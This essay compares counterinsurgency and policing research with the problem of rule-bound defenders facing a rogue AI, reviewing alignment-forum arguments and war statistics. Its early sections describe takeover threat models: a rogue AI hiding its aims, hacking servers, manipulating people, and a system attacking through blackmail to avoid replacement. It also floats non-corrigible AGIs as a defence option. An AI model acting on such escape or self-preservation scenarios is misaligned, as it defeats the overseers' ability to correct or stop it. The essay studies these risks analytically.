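# Counterinsurgency and law enforcement as comparisons for AI defenders bound by rules

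## The comparison and its terms

An insurgency is an organized armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow, expel or break away from a government, and counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat it. Law enforcement does related work against people who break the law for money or for a cause. In both, one side accepts rules about how it may fight and the other accepts few or none. Some AI risk researchers expect a similar contest between AI systems, and work in the field already borrows the vocabulary of counterinsurgency. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" at the research institute RAND, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

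A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. If many powerful AI systems exist, some may go rogue, and people may have to rely on the others to stop them. Those others would be rule-bound defenders, meaning states, firms or AI systems that accept legal, ethical or supervisory limits on how they fight. The rogue would be an unconstrained adversary, which accepts no such limits, though it may still lack resources or need secrecy. The question is how much the rules disadvantage the defender, and whether they also bring benefits that make up for it.

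### The argument about AI defenders

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AGIs, even powerful ones, would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, defence may take more resources than anyone will commit, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. The comparison with soldiers and police begins with that last reason. Suppose an AGI could halt an attack by seizing control of a hundred thousand strangers' computers. Somebody would have to give it permission, and that person could not easily tell whether it was one of the good AGIs.

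Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The options he thought might work are drastic: forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, deploying friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible" (that do not let humans correct them or switch them off), or building an enormous defence system in the aftermath of a catastrophe. All three require the defender to give up some restraint, and Byrnes thought responsible people were unlikely to do so, partly because they are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively.

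Moral scruples can restrain a defender even when no law does. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes a danger from people whose AGIs obey them. Herd argued that more ethical owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction and will delay aggressive moves that could win, while a more selfish owner will order them. One commenter saw a contradiction, because if the first to strike wins, a well-meaning group could also win by striking first and then use its victory to prevent further attacks. Herd conceded that the capability would be the same, but he worried about who would be willing to use it.

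*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) makes the legal half of the case most clearly. The controllers of a defensive AI that does what they intend are legal persons whom courts can hold liable, so in practice the AI has to stay within the law. The more powerful the AI, the greater the public backlash would be if it broke the law, to the point where it might need to take over the world itself to break even minor laws. A rogue AI, meanwhile, could spread to every server it hacked, manipulate people and hire helpers with stolen money. In another post, quoted by the forum reader Max Ra, Byrnes added wars, pandemics and blackouts to these options and wrote that an out-of-control AGI does not have to coordinate human actors who disagree.

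Barten and Martin weigh this against what a lawful defender can have and an outlaw mostly cannot: money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Researchers who study human conflict discuss some of these as legitimacy and informing. Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to rule and that they should obey it. Informing means giving the authorities information about an insurgent or criminal group, from outside or inside it. If rules help a defender at all, they probably do so through advantages like these, but Barten and Martin do not estimate how much. Their post is an essay, which Barten says was written partly with AI, and it leaves the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

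### Copying the adversary's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) offers a more hopeful view. It describes the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. An AI is unaligned, roughly, when it doesn't try to do what its operators want, and "stealing" a strategy means copying it.

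A symmetry argument motivates the assumption. If a rogue AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI hold the other 99 percent, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the rogue. If every group can copy whatever the rogue does, no group should do worse than the rogue, and the humans should keep about 99 percent of the influence. The argument does not require defence to be easier than attack. In the discussion below the post, the researcher Wei Dai remarked that the assumption looked more like a goal to work towards than a fact, and Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments.

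A group bound by rules may not have a strategy "analogous" to the rogue's. If the rogue's best strategy is to steal computing power, a law-abiding group has to find a lawful substitute that works about as well, such as buying the computing power, and sometimes there won't be one. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, listed moral constraints among the ways the assumption could fail, since a competitor may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents are not. He added that good agents may have frail biological humans to protect, and that the most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that they would refuse to cause. The classic remedy is to keep the dangerous competitor from arising or growing. Carlsmith thought the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he also found it frightening, because control on that scale could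 turn totalitarian or end growth and experiment.

Human oversight creates a separate difficulty. Wei Dai argued that an AI which defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and that unaligned AIs will exploit them. For example, a user who fails to understand a subtle strategy cannot copy it. Christiano replied that he meant a broad kind of deference, in which the user wants resources and control over them, and the AI works out how to achieve this. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano doubted that any such inconsistency hid an important problem, and the exchange did not settle the matter. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the concern to war. It argues that humans may be choosing a losing strategy if they insist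 on AIs that carry out simple orders predictably and will not delegate the whole war effort to systems working at superhuman speed.

How much a handicap matters depends on the kind of contest. Suppose that rules make each of the 99 human groups only half as effective as the rogue. If influence simply adds up, the humans still finish with about 98 percent of it (49.5 parts out of 50.5), so the handicap matters little. If one successful attack decides everything, a large lead in resources may help very little. Barten and Martin made the same distinction. They favoured many layers of imperfect defence, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, but warned that this model fails wherever victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover. We cannot tell from an argument from symmetry which kind of contest we would be in.

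### Four kinds of constraint

The term "the rules" covers at least four different constraints, and a defender can be under one without the others.

*Permitted means* are the methods a defender may use. A householder may fit locks and an alarm but in most places may not rig a shotgun to the door of an empty house. In war, the limits also cover whom a soldier may harm. Selective violence is aimed at individuals for what they have done, while indiscriminate violence harms people because of where they live or which group they belong to, regardless of what they have done.

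A *standard of proof* is how sure a defender must be before it acts. A bank will block a card after one odd purchase, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to imprison someone for fraud. The standard is usually higher when a mistake would do more harm, so the defender usually needs more time to gather evidence before it can use its strongest measures.

*Jurisdiction* is the area, or the set of people, over which a defender has authority. A police officer who chases a stolen car to a national border normally has to stop and call a colleague on the other side, while the thief keeps driving. An adversary can use a place beyond a defender's jurisdiction as a sanctuary, where it can rest, train or operate out of its enemy's reach. It benefits even more if it has an external sponsor, a foreign state or community that supplies money, arms or refuge.

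*Accountability* means that somebody can make the defender answer for its actions and penalize it. If the police search the wrong house, their chief may have to explain it to a judge, and the mayor who appointed the chief may have to explain it to voters. Human supervision of an AI system is also a form of accountability, but an operator who must approve every step judges actions beforehand, while courts and voters mostly judge them afterward. The adversary can act while the operator is deciding.

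Barten and Martin's list of legal forms for a defensive AI shows how the constraints trade off against each other. An AI security company could protect its clients' systems but would have few lawful options on anyone else's servers. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only on its own state's territory and only after somebody had broken a law, so it could do nothing against a rogue that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An AI army could act abroad under the law of war, but typically not against its own citizens, and other states might treat its actions as an act of war. An AI secret service would run a similar risk if somebody discovered its operations. The least constrained form is an AI "sovereign", which takes over the functions of a state and may do whatever the constitution allows. It is not obvious who could hold a sovereign to account, and Barten and Martin suggested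 that it might have to seek its own democratic mandate. Legislatures could also write more permissive rules for defensive AI, but those rules might themselves threaten citizens.

### Insurgents, terrorists and criminals

The human adversaries differ most in their aims. Insurgents want political power, whether to govern the country, govern part of it, or drive out a foreign ruler. The government they fight, local or foreign, is called the incumbent. Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, used mainly against civilians to frighten a wider audience and so produce a political effect. Governments have never agreed on a definition, partly because terrorism is a method that insurgents also use. Organized crime is a business whose members use violence and bribery to protect a continuing illegal income, and most of them would rather corrupt a government than replace it. Real groups mix these types.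 The FARC in Colombia fought for decades to take power and paid for much of the fighting with cocaine money.

The common picture of an insurgency can be out of date. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, complained that states and their security forces still expect versions of Mao Zedong's "people's war", which reflected the technology and society of its time. He predicted networked, global insurgencies that would fight mainly through social media and the virtual world.

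Where a rogue AI would fit depends on what it was trying to do. Barten and Martin described two scenarios. In one, the AI becomes embedded in the economy and perhaps the military, hides its aims, gathers resources and then attacks, which is close to an insurgent's bid for power. In the other, a less capable system attacks early, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it, and uses cyberattacks, blackmail and extortion to try to survive. That looks more like terrorism or racketeering, at least at first.

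Winning means something different in each case. Insurgents win if they take over the government, gain independence or see a foreign army leave. The incumbent government wins if it is still in power when the armed campaign ends and has not granted the insurgents' central demand. Many wars end in a compromise. A terrorist group wins if its violence changes policy, and a government has done well enough if attacks fall to a level ordinary policing can handle. A criminal organization wins by staying in business. Police rarely expect to eliminate crime, and they count fewer murders or a smaller illegal market as success.

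Defenders against AI may face a harsher standard than foreign armies in small wars, which can usually go home if they lose. Barten and Martin defined a takeover as the point after which nobody can stop the AI, so a defender who loses once cannot recover. How the defender wins also matters, because a state that beat a rogue AI by abolishing courts and elections would survive but fail to protect what its rules were meant to protect.

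### Human conflict as evidence

Nobody has a record of AI takeovers to study, and Barten and Martin admitted that thinking about the threat rests on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiment. Human conflict at least supplies cases in which governments under very different rules fought weaker opponents who ignored those rules. There are many such cases, and some of the governments lost. These opponents were people, who tire, quarrel and cannot copy themselves, so a finding about them applies to software only if the reason for it also applies.

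Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question. Theory proposes reasons why strong states lose small wars. Cross-national statistics cover many wars and armed groups, so researchers can test whether outcomes vary with brutality, type of government, sanctuary, or decapitation, which is the killing or capture of a group's leaders. Data from within single wars track violence, aid and informing from one district to the next. Historical comparisons examine a few campaigns in detail, including Malaya, Algeria and Iraq. Official inquiries have had access to secret records on torture, internment and surveillance. Studies of policing cover cartels, mafias and online crime. In online crime, a takedown is an operation that seizes or disables a criminal service's servers, accounts or websites. Displacement, the movement of illegal activity to another place, method or group, can undo the gain. The newest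 and most limited evidence comes from incidents with AI agents, such as the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Apart from the theory and a few experiments, nearly all of this research is open to selection effects, distortions that arise because the cases differed before anyone applied the policy being studied. Governments do not pick their methods at random. If they turn to brutality mostly when they are already losing, brutal campaigns will show a poor record even if the brutality made no difference. Restraint can also look more effective than it is, since a government may keep to its rules mainly in the wars that were easy to win.

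## Theories of why strong states lose small wars

A strong state usually has more soldiers, money and weapons than the insurgents it fights, so a theory of its defeat has to identify some other weakness. The political scientists Andrew Mack and Gil Merom looked for it in the state's domestic politics. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas and a group of researchers who built a model of informing looked instead at the villages and neighbourhoods where the war is fought.

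### Mack: unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, began with a puzzle about Indochina. France had held it for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, and then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops there. The United States later sent 500,000 and also withdrew. The insurgents had no means of invading either country or of destroying its armed forces. Mack's explanation runs as follows:

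1. The foreign power occupies the insurgents' country, and they cannot threaten its own. For them the war is total, while for the foreign power it is limited.
2. Since its survival is not at stake, the foreign government cannot mobilize fully. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the US population.
3. The insurgents avoid battles on their enemy's terms, so the war drags on. Casualties, taxes and conscription begin to compete with everything else that voters and officials want.
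4. The war divides the public and the political elite, and the quarrel itself becomes one of the costs.
5. The government withdraws, though its army could have fought on.

The army can't easily solve this problem by changing its tactics. If it spreads out to hold territory, its units are vulnerable to attack, and if it concentrates them, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops would let it hold territory without spreading its units too thin, but would make the problem at home worse.

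Rules play only a small part in this account. Mack thought people question the morality of a war mainly when little is at stake for them. The bombing of Dresden, he wrote, caused no moral outrage in Britain during the Second World War, while the bombing of Vietnamese civilians caused a great deal in America. In Algiers, French troops used widespread torture to break the network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. The torture helped stir up opposition in France, which gave up Algeria within four years. But Mack believed the French turned against the war mostly because of the harm it did to them, and only partly because of what it did to Algerians.

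He also doubted that democracy was the underlying cause of these defeats. A dictatorship can silence protest and hide its losses, but its elite may still disagree about whether the war is worth the money. He used Portugal as his example. He had already finished the article when officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in 1974, and he added the coup to his conclusion as support.

Mack said he was offering a framework and not a model to test, partly because there were too few such wars for statistical analysis. Evidence could still refute one of his claims, that internal dissent lay behind every withdrawal insurgents had forced. A foreign power that abandoned a long war without serious division at home would be a counterexample. His own account of Indonesia comes close, since he wrote that the critical factor in the Dutch decision to settle was an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan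 aid.

If Mack was right, a defender that knew it was fighting for survival against a rogue AI should not lose the will to fight in this way. A defender that still saw the threat as small might, because spending on defence would have to compete with its other priorities.

### Merom: a public that rejects brutality

Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, credited Mack with inspiring many of his ideas but rejected the common view that insurgents win because they care more. The Kurds and the Tibetans have shown courage and have suffered more than the Algerians did, yet they have failed. Rebels in the ancient world risked extermination and usually lost. Merom concluded that the important difference is whether the strong side is a democracy.

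His theory has three variables. "Instrumental dependence" is how much the state relies on society for the means to fight, especially soldiers. "Normative difference" is the gap between the state and the liberal part of the public over how much sacrifice and brutality is legitimate. "Political relevance" is how much influence that part of the public has over policy. All three tend to be high when a democracy fights a long small war.

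The process begins when the state sends many of its citizens to fight. As casualties mount, some people decide that the war isn't worth the losses. The army can save soldiers' lives by using more firepower and taking less care about whom it hits, but then reports of brutality reach home and people begin to oppose the war on moral grounds too. If the government holds back, the insurgents gain the initiative. If it lies to the public or represses its critics to keep fighting, the war starts to look like a threat to democracy, and opposition grows further.

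Merom drew the underlying trade-off as a curve. One axis measures how many casualties of its own a society will tolerate, and the other how much violence against others. To win, a state needs a combination on the curve, so a society that accepts fewer deaths among its soldiers has to accept more brutality by them. A stronger or more determined insurgency moves the curve outward and makes both demands heavier. Arreguín-Toft (2005), reviewing *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, summarized the thesis as a refusal of sacrifice in both sustained and inflicted casualties. (His own theory traces outcomes to how the two sides' strategies match.)

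All this assumes that brutality works. Merom argued that for most of history it did, and that it was also cheap. He compared Germany's suppression of revolts in East and South-West Africa in 1904–1907 with Britain's war against the Boers in 1899–1902:

| | Germany in Africa | Britain against the Boers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops used | about 18,000 | about 449,000 |
| Cost | £22 million | £220 million |
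| Deaths caused | perhaps 400,000 | about 25,000 |

Britain lost some 22,000 soldiers against the Boers, more than Germany deployed in total. Merom admitted that the choice of strategy could not explain the whole difference. The Boers also had modern rifles and artillery, and were probably harder to beat.

In his two main cases, France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon, a democracy lost a war despite its military superiority. He chose them to show how the process works, not to test whether it applies generally. They are good evidence that a public can end a war, but they can't show whether more brutality would have won it.

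The theory also does not cover very small wars. Quiggin (2004), in a review also titled *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, pointed out that a state can fight a war like the 1983 American invasion of Grenada with spare capacity in its professional forces. The state needs little from society, and the war usually ends before opposition can develop.

If Merom is right, democracies should do worse in long small wars than equally powerful dictatorships, and worst where they rely heavily on conscripts or reservists. If dictatorships lost about as often, that would count against his theory. Evidence that brutal campaigns fail even where nobody at home can object would be more damaging, because it would undermine his premise that winning requires brutality.

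### Kalyvas: control and collaboration

A soldier fighting insurgents usually can't tell who they are. Kalyvas called this the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. He cited a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with insurgents. Insurgents have the same problem identifying informers. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people through betrayal from within than through German action.

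Both sides therefore need civilians to collaborate, and Kalyvas argued that civilians do so mainly with whoever controls the place where they live. An armed group that is present day and night can punish people who help its enemy and protect people who help it. Most people want above all to survive, so they go along with the group, whatever they thought of it before the war. The information they provide lets the group find its remaining enemies and tighten its hold. Besides using fear, a group in control can gain collaboration by keeping its rival out, providing benefits and watching what people do.

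Kalyvas supported his claim that collaboration follows control with many examples. British observers reported in 1949 that Greek villagers were surly when government troops first arrived but began to provide intelligence once they saw that the troops meant to stay. In Vietnam, the government moved resentful peasants into refugee camps. Many of them sympathized with the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, but the camps never became a serious security problem. Kalyvas called this evidence anecdotal, and control is also easier to win where people already favour you. The theory would be weakened if collaboration in a district still followed its pre-war politics after control had changed hands.

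Whether violence helps a group depends on whom it harms. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 adults, 20 are insurgents, and soldiers come to seize ten people.

If the soldiers seize ten of the village's 1,000 people at random, they catch 0.2 insurgents on average. Everyone runs a 1 percent risk of being seized, so staying out of the insurgency makes a villager no safer. If the soldiers instead act on tips that are 80 percent accurate, they seize eight of the 20 insurgents and two of the 980 civilians. A civilian's risk falls to about 0.2 percent, while an insurgent's rises to 40 percent, roughly 200 times as high. To catch eight insurgents at random, the soldiers would have to seize about 400 people.

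In this theory, indiscriminate violence fails because obedience no longer protects anyone, and rebellion can even become the safer choice. If half the insurgents are away in the hills on the day of the random sweep, an insurgent's average risk is about 0.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a neighbour who stayed loyal. Selective violence also fails if the information is bad. If villagers inform on each other to settle private scores, their tips might be only 2 percent accurate, which is no better than chance.

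In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence takes far less effort than selective violence, so groups that lack resources and information are more likely to use it. He limited the claim that it backfires to certain conditions, which he thought were common. The main exception is a very unequal contest, in which the weaker side can't protect anyone and terrified civilians have no one else to turn to. The theory predicts that indiscriminate attacks will reduce civilians' collaboration with an army wherever the insurgents can still offer protection. If civilians there regularly became more helpful to the army after such attacks, the theory would be wrong.

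Selective violence isn't always lawful. A death squad with an accurate list is selective, while an air raid that obeys the law of war may seem random to the people being bombed. Kalyvas's argument therefore gives a defender a reason to target accurately, but not necessarily a reason to hold trials.

### The information model

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, 2011) models the need for information as a game with three players. Rebels choose how much violence to use (*v*). The government chooses how much force to use (*m*) and how many services, such as clinics or clean water, to provide (*g*). Civilians then choose whether to inform on the rebels.

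We can solve a simplified version by starting with the last move. Informing has a cost, *n*, which includes the danger of retaliation and the shame of talking to the authorities. Only the civilians know *n*, and the other players know only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *N*. If the government gains control, civilians who informed receive *g − n*. If the rebels keep control, civilians suffer the violence and receive *−v*. Civilians therefore inform when

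*g + v > n*,

which happens with probability *(g + v)/N*.

Force achieves nothing without information. With it, force succeeds with probability *h*, which rises as the government increases *m*. The government's chance of gaining control is therefore

*p = h(g + v)/N*.

The rebels want to do damage, but their attacks fail if the government gains control, and attacks take effort. Suppose they maximize *v(1 − p) − v²/2*, where the last term is the cost of the effort. Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives

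*v = (N − hg)/(N + 2h)*.

The government wants to minimize the sum of the damage and its spending on force and services. The published model uses more general functions.

With the other variables in the formula fixed, violence falls when services increase, because civilians have more to gain from a government victory. It also falls when force becomes more effective. It rises with *N*, because rebels can attack more when they can make informing more dangerous. They still have to hold back somewhat, since their own violence gives civilians a reason to inform.

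Force and services also make each other more effective. When *N* is 4, adding one unit of services cuts violence from 0.80 to 0.70 if *h* is 0.5, and from 0.67 to 0.50 if *h* is 1. If *h* is zero, services don't reduce violence, because the government can't act on what it hears.

Civilians in this model will inform on rebels if they expect life under government control to be enough better to make informing worthwhile, even if they dislike the government or think it illegitimate. The model would be wrong if services that people valued, and would lose under the rebels, led to neither more tips nor less violence. Researchers have since tested it with data from within single wars.

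### Where the theories conflict

Merom treats restraint as a handicap because it keeps the army from using a method he thinks would win. In the information model, restraint may instead lead civilians to share intelligence. The version above leaves out the harm that government forces do to civilians. If we add it as *d*, civilians inform when *g − d + v > n*, so each unit of harm cancels a unit of services.

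Take *N* as 4 and *g* as 1 again, and compare three invented armies:

| | Success rate with information (*h*) | Harm to civilians (*d*) | Rebel violence (*v*) | Government's chance of control (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 6% |
| Moderate rules | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Very strict rules | 0.2 | 0 | 0.86 | 9% |

The army with moderate rules does best, even though its force is less effective than it would be with no rules. Very strict rules leave more rebel violence than no rules, because the army can do so little with the tips it receives. Whether restraint helps depends on how much information it brings in and how much it reduces the army's effectiveness, and neither amount can be determined from theory alone.

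Merom could object that the model rules out his answer by assuming that an army needs tips, which is true only if it cares whom it kills. German troops needed no informers in 1904 when they drove the Herero people of South-West Africa into a desert and sealed off the way out. Merom accepted that brutality can harden a population's resistance, but he argued that beyond some threshold fear outweighs anger. Kalyvas's exception for very unequal contests fits this argument. Both sides could therefore be right about different levels of violence. If so, a democracy that only partly relaxed its rules might lose its informers without frightening the population into submission.

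Kalyvas's account also differs from the information model on whether control or information comes first. In the model, the promise of services can persuade people to inform before the government has control. Kalyvas thought that benefits lose much of their influence once a war turns violent, because a clinic is little use to someone the rebels will kill for informing. He would expect a permanent garrison to bring in more tips than a new clinic.

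The dispute over restraint is easier to test within a war than between wars. The information model predicts that after government forces kill civilians in a district, they will receive fewer tips and insurgents will attack more often. If Merom is right about brutality, attacks should fall when the killing is severe enough.

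## Statistics across wars: strategy, regime type and brutality

A theory based on Algeria and Vietnam may not fit other wars. To find out, researchers list every war of a certain kind, code each one (assign it to categories such as "democracy" or "guerrilla war"), and check which categories are correlated with victory. The results depend heavily on the coding and on which states entered which wars.

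### Matched and mismatched strategies

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) argued that a strong state loses when it picks the wrong strategy for its opponent. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy tries to destroy its will to fight. For the weak side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which wears down the stronger army while avoiding pitched battles. For the strong side, it is mainly what Arreguín-Toft called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by harming civilians.

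If both sides use the same approach, nothing blunts the strong side's advantage and it should win quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war drags on, and the strong side's public or elite loses patience, much as Mack described. That gives four predictions:

| Strong side | Weak side | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Conventional defence | Strong side |
| Conventional attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side |
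| Barbarism | Conventional defence | Weak side |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side |

A rule-bound defender should worry most about Arreguín-Toft's prediction that barbarism beats guerrillas. Guerrillas need places to hide and civilians who feed them and tell them where the enemy is, and an army that destroys either can defeat them. His example is Russia's conquest of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, when Russian soldiers felled the forests of Chechnya until they could bring up heavy artillery against the rebels' mountain strongholds. He added that guerrillas rely on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their homes and families within the enemy's reach. When Boer commanders debated whether to surrender in 1900, faith in British civility tipped them towards fighting on. The British later held Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children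 died.

Arreguín-Toft tested the predictions on wars from 1800 to 1998 in a standard dataset, the Correlates of War. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the strong side was still at least five times as powerful.

| | Number of conflicts | Strong side won |
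|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% |

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. As the theory predicts, the wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 for the others.

The weak point is the group of 22, of which the strong side won eight. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 20 to 57 percent, and if three of the 14 defeats had been victories, the strong side would have won half. Some of the defeats are also debatable, since Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side.

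The coding takes a lot of judgment. In Vietnam he identified all four combinations at once: the bombing of the North, battles against regular units, search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas, and brutality against the guerrillas' supporters. He nevertheless coded the war as a single entry, a direct attack on an indirect defence. Where strategies changed over time, he coded the last combination, so the Boer War counts as barbarism against guerrillas and as a success for the theory. But the last strategy may be a result of how the war was going, since an army that has lost its big battles often has nothing left to try except guerrilla warfare.

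These figures also don't show whether barbarism works. Arreguín-Toft checked the four predictions together, so the 76.8 percent combines brutal campaigns against guerrillas with ordinary wars between regular armies. If most of the victories came in the regular wars, the average would be high even with barbarism usually failing. He thought barbarism was risky even when it was effective, because people at home might find out and other states might intervene.

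The scheme also has no category for a restrained campaign against guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft noted eight conflicts, including Malaya and Cyprus, in which amnesties, reforms or other conciliation affected the outcome. He also described US Marine platoons in Vietnam that worked with local villagers to secure one hamlet after another. The statistics omit these methods, which are the ones most relevant to a rule-bound defender.

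Guerrilla warfare is not a reliable way to win, either. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, compared types of civil war and found that governments tend to win irregular wars, in which rebels avoid open battle, while rebels win more often in conventional ones. Guerrillas would not necessarily do better by fighting conventionally, because rebels who can field a regular army are usually stronger to begin with.

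Arreguín-Toft also tried to explain why weak sides have been winning more often. Their share of victories rose from about 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to around half after 1950. He pointed out that the great powers trained after 1945 for tank warfare in Europe, while insurgents elsewhere copied Mao, so mismatches in strategy rose from 5.9 percent of conflicts in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. This increase is too small to explain the trend. If the win rates in his table had stayed constant, it would have raised the weak side's share of victories only from about 26 to 32 percent. Something else must have made strong states lose more often, whichever strategies the two sides used.

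Arreguín-Toft claims in his 2005 book of the same title that the pattern holds regardless of weapons technology and type of government. Other researchers have argued that each of these factors matters independently.

### Mechanized armies

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) attributed the long decline in government victories to mechanization, which spread through armies after the First World War. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched and took much of their food from the villages they passed, so they dealt with local people constantly. Soldiers in a mechanized army get their supplies from the rear and often see a village only from their vehicles. They learn less about who lives there, so they have more trouble telling insurgents from civilians and rewarding or punishing the right people.

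In "Rage Against the Machines" (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per vehicle and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had help from abroad were also more likely to lose. To test whether mechanized armies lose because they gather less information from local people, they also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–2004, one with far more vehicles than the other.

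But in the same decades nationalism also spread, colonial empires lost their legitimacy, and the superpowers began arming each other's enemies. A statistical control can remove a factor's influence only as well as researchers can measure that factor, and nobody has a good measure of nationalism in 1850. Van Wie and Jacob Walden later compared American and British units in Iraq and argued that a force's equipment matters, but so does how commanders use the force.

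If Lyall and Wilson are right, strong states lose partly because of how they build their armies, and dropping the rules would not help. The Soviet army in Afghanistan was heavily armoured and showed little restraint, but still withdrew after a decade.

### Do democracies do worse?

Merom's theory implies that democracies should lose small wars more often than dictatorships. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objected that most research behind this common belief had studied only democracies. Without dictatorships for comparison, that research could not show whether democracies lose more often.

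Even a study that includes dictatorships can misjudge the effect of democracy, because democracies and dictatorships have tended to fight different wars. In many of their best-known campaigns, democracies fought to hold foreign territory, as France did in Algeria, while dictatorships have often fought rebels at home. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers lose more often, perhaps because they know the country less well and can leave. Suppose that any government wins 30 percent of its occupations and 60 percent of its wars at home. If 80 of every 100 wars fought by democracies are occupations, and only 20 of every 100 fought by dictatorships, then democracies will win 36 percent of their wars and dictatorships 54 percent. This gap could be mistaken for an effect of democracy, but it comes entirely from the different mix of wars.

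Researchers can use matching to deal with this. They pair each democracy with a non-democracy that resembles it in other respects, such as being an occupier, then discard the cases that have no close counterpart and compare the rest. When Lyall did this, he found no link between democracy and defeat, and no sign that democracies fought shorter wars. However, matching cannot account for anything the researcher did not measure, and the discarded cases may be the ones people care about most.

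Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, thought that comparing the outcomes of wars might miss the main effect of regime type. She compared this to testing vitamin C on patients already in hospital with flu, where the vitamin might save nobody even if it had kept other people from catching flu. Similarly, if democracies are good at counterinsurgency, rebels may not challenge them. If democracies are bad at it, they may buy off their opponents before a war starts. Either way, the democracies that end up fighting should do about as well as other governments.

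She collected data on every country with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007, including years of peace. To include smaller conflicts, she counted any insurgency that killed at least 25 people in a year. She left out foreign interventions because governments enter those for different reasons, and because including them would confuse the effect of democracy with that of occupation. Democracies were significantly less likely to win before matching, but the difference was no longer significant afterward.

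Getmansky then separated two features of democracy that might pull in opposite directions:

- *A large winning coalition* means that a leader needs the support of many people to stay in office. It is cheaper to please a crowd with roads and schools than with private favours, so such leaders tend to provide more public services. Countries with large coalitions were about half as likely as similar countries to have an insurgency begin in a given year (a ratio of 0.51, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.8). Among governments already at war, coalition size had no significant effect on victory.
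- *Constraints on the executive* are the limits that legislatures, courts and other institutions place on a leader. They had no significant effect on whether an insurgency began or on whether the government won.

She concluded that strong courts and legislatures do not make democracies worse at counterinsurgency. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Earlier in the same article, she explained that a government handicapped by its institutions might attract more challenges but also try harder to avoid war through concessions. These effects could cancel out, so the number of insurgencies would look normal despite a real handicap. Her matched samples also leave out some important countries. The one for overall democracy excludes most years of the Soviet Union and China, and all years of the United States because no dictatorship resembles it closely enough.

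Still, her measure of executive constraints is the closest any of these datasets comes to measuring rules. It covers accountability but not permitted means, standards of proof or jurisdiction. For example, a leader who answers to a parliament may still have its permission to bomb villages.

Asal, Deloughery and Sin (2016) reopened the dispute in *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency*, arguing that earlier work had missed the effect of political inclusion. They found that neither democratic procedures nor inclusion made a difference alone, but that states with both lost significantly more often. Their explanation, which is close to Merom's, is that inclusive democracies are unwilling to be as ruthless as winning requires. But this is their interpretation, and something else about these states might explain the result. Getmansky's argument also applies here. If inclusive democracies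 rarely face insurgencies, the ones that do may have unusually stubborn opponents.

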